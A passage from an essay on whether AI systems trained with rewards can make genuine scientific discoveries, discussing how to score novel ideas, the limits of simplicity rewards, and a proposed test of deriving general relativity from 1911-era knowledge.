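Someone has to score a new question or concept before training can reward it. Djajadikerta points out that automated research systems mostly judge ideas by their consistency with existing science, so a new way of framing a field would score badly. Experiments may also fail to show whether the new framing is better. For example, Einstein's special relativity and an older theory by Hendrik Lorentz at first explained the known data about equally well.

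A developer could reward simplicity instead. AI Feynman, a program that looks for the simplest equation behind data, recovered all 100 test equations from a physics course, while earlier software recovered 71. But people had already chosen the variables for those equations. In the 1840s, William Farr found that cholera deaths in London fell with height above the Thames, and blamed bad air in low places. Djajadikerta argues that an AI system trained on Farr's records could have predicted deaths well but would not have arrived at the idea of a microbe in the water, which nobody had recorded.

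Simplicity can also appear too late to guide the search. Zahavy notes that Einstein had to adopt the mathematics of curved space, which made his theory more complicated long before it became simple. Confirmation came even later. Astronomers first measured the predicted bending of starlight in 1919, 12 years after he began. A reward for fruitful ideas would have to be delayed as long or based on someone's guess about which ideas will prove fruitful.

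Because of these difficulties, solving a stated problem doesn't test whether a system seeks out anomalies. The problem specifies where to look, and the checker determines when to stop. The unit distance model did explore the possibility that an accepted belief was false, but Erdős had already identified that belief as worth testing and offered $500 for a proof or disproof. Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through whole lists of problems. To test for anomaly-seeking, a researcher would have to give the system a body of results without a question and see what it picks out.

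### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test that comes closer. As The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026), he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This would rule out a possibility Gowers raises about recent proofs, that an apparently original idea was already in the training data.

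Einstein put forward the equivalence principle in 1907, so a system trained on the physics of 1911 could read about it. Testing whether a system could come up with the principle on its own would require a cutoff of 1906. A system with the 1911 cutoff would still have to find the right mathematics and the final equations, but Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly do that if it started from Einstein's assumptions.

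The instructions matter as much. A system asked for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity has already been given the problem to solve. In a harder version, researchers would ask which parts of physics most need revision, or let the system read without asking it anything. Mercury's orbit would then be one odd figure among thousands of ordinary ones. Researchers could record whether the system mentioned it, explained it away with the hypothetical planet Vulcan, or treated it as a reason to doubt Newton's theory.

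The test would show the effect of reward only if researchers also trained two copies of one model, one with RL and one by imitation, on problems physicists could already solve at the time. If the RL copy proposed fewer new theories or overlooked the anomaly in Mercury's orbit more often, the critics would have direct evidence.

Judges who already know general relativity would also make the test too easy. If a system produced 10,000 theories and one resembled Einstein's, a modern physicist could pick it out, but a scientist in 1911 could not have done so with the same confidence. To show discovery in Sutton's sense, the system would have to choose that theory itself and explain, from the evidence available at the time, why it was better than the others.
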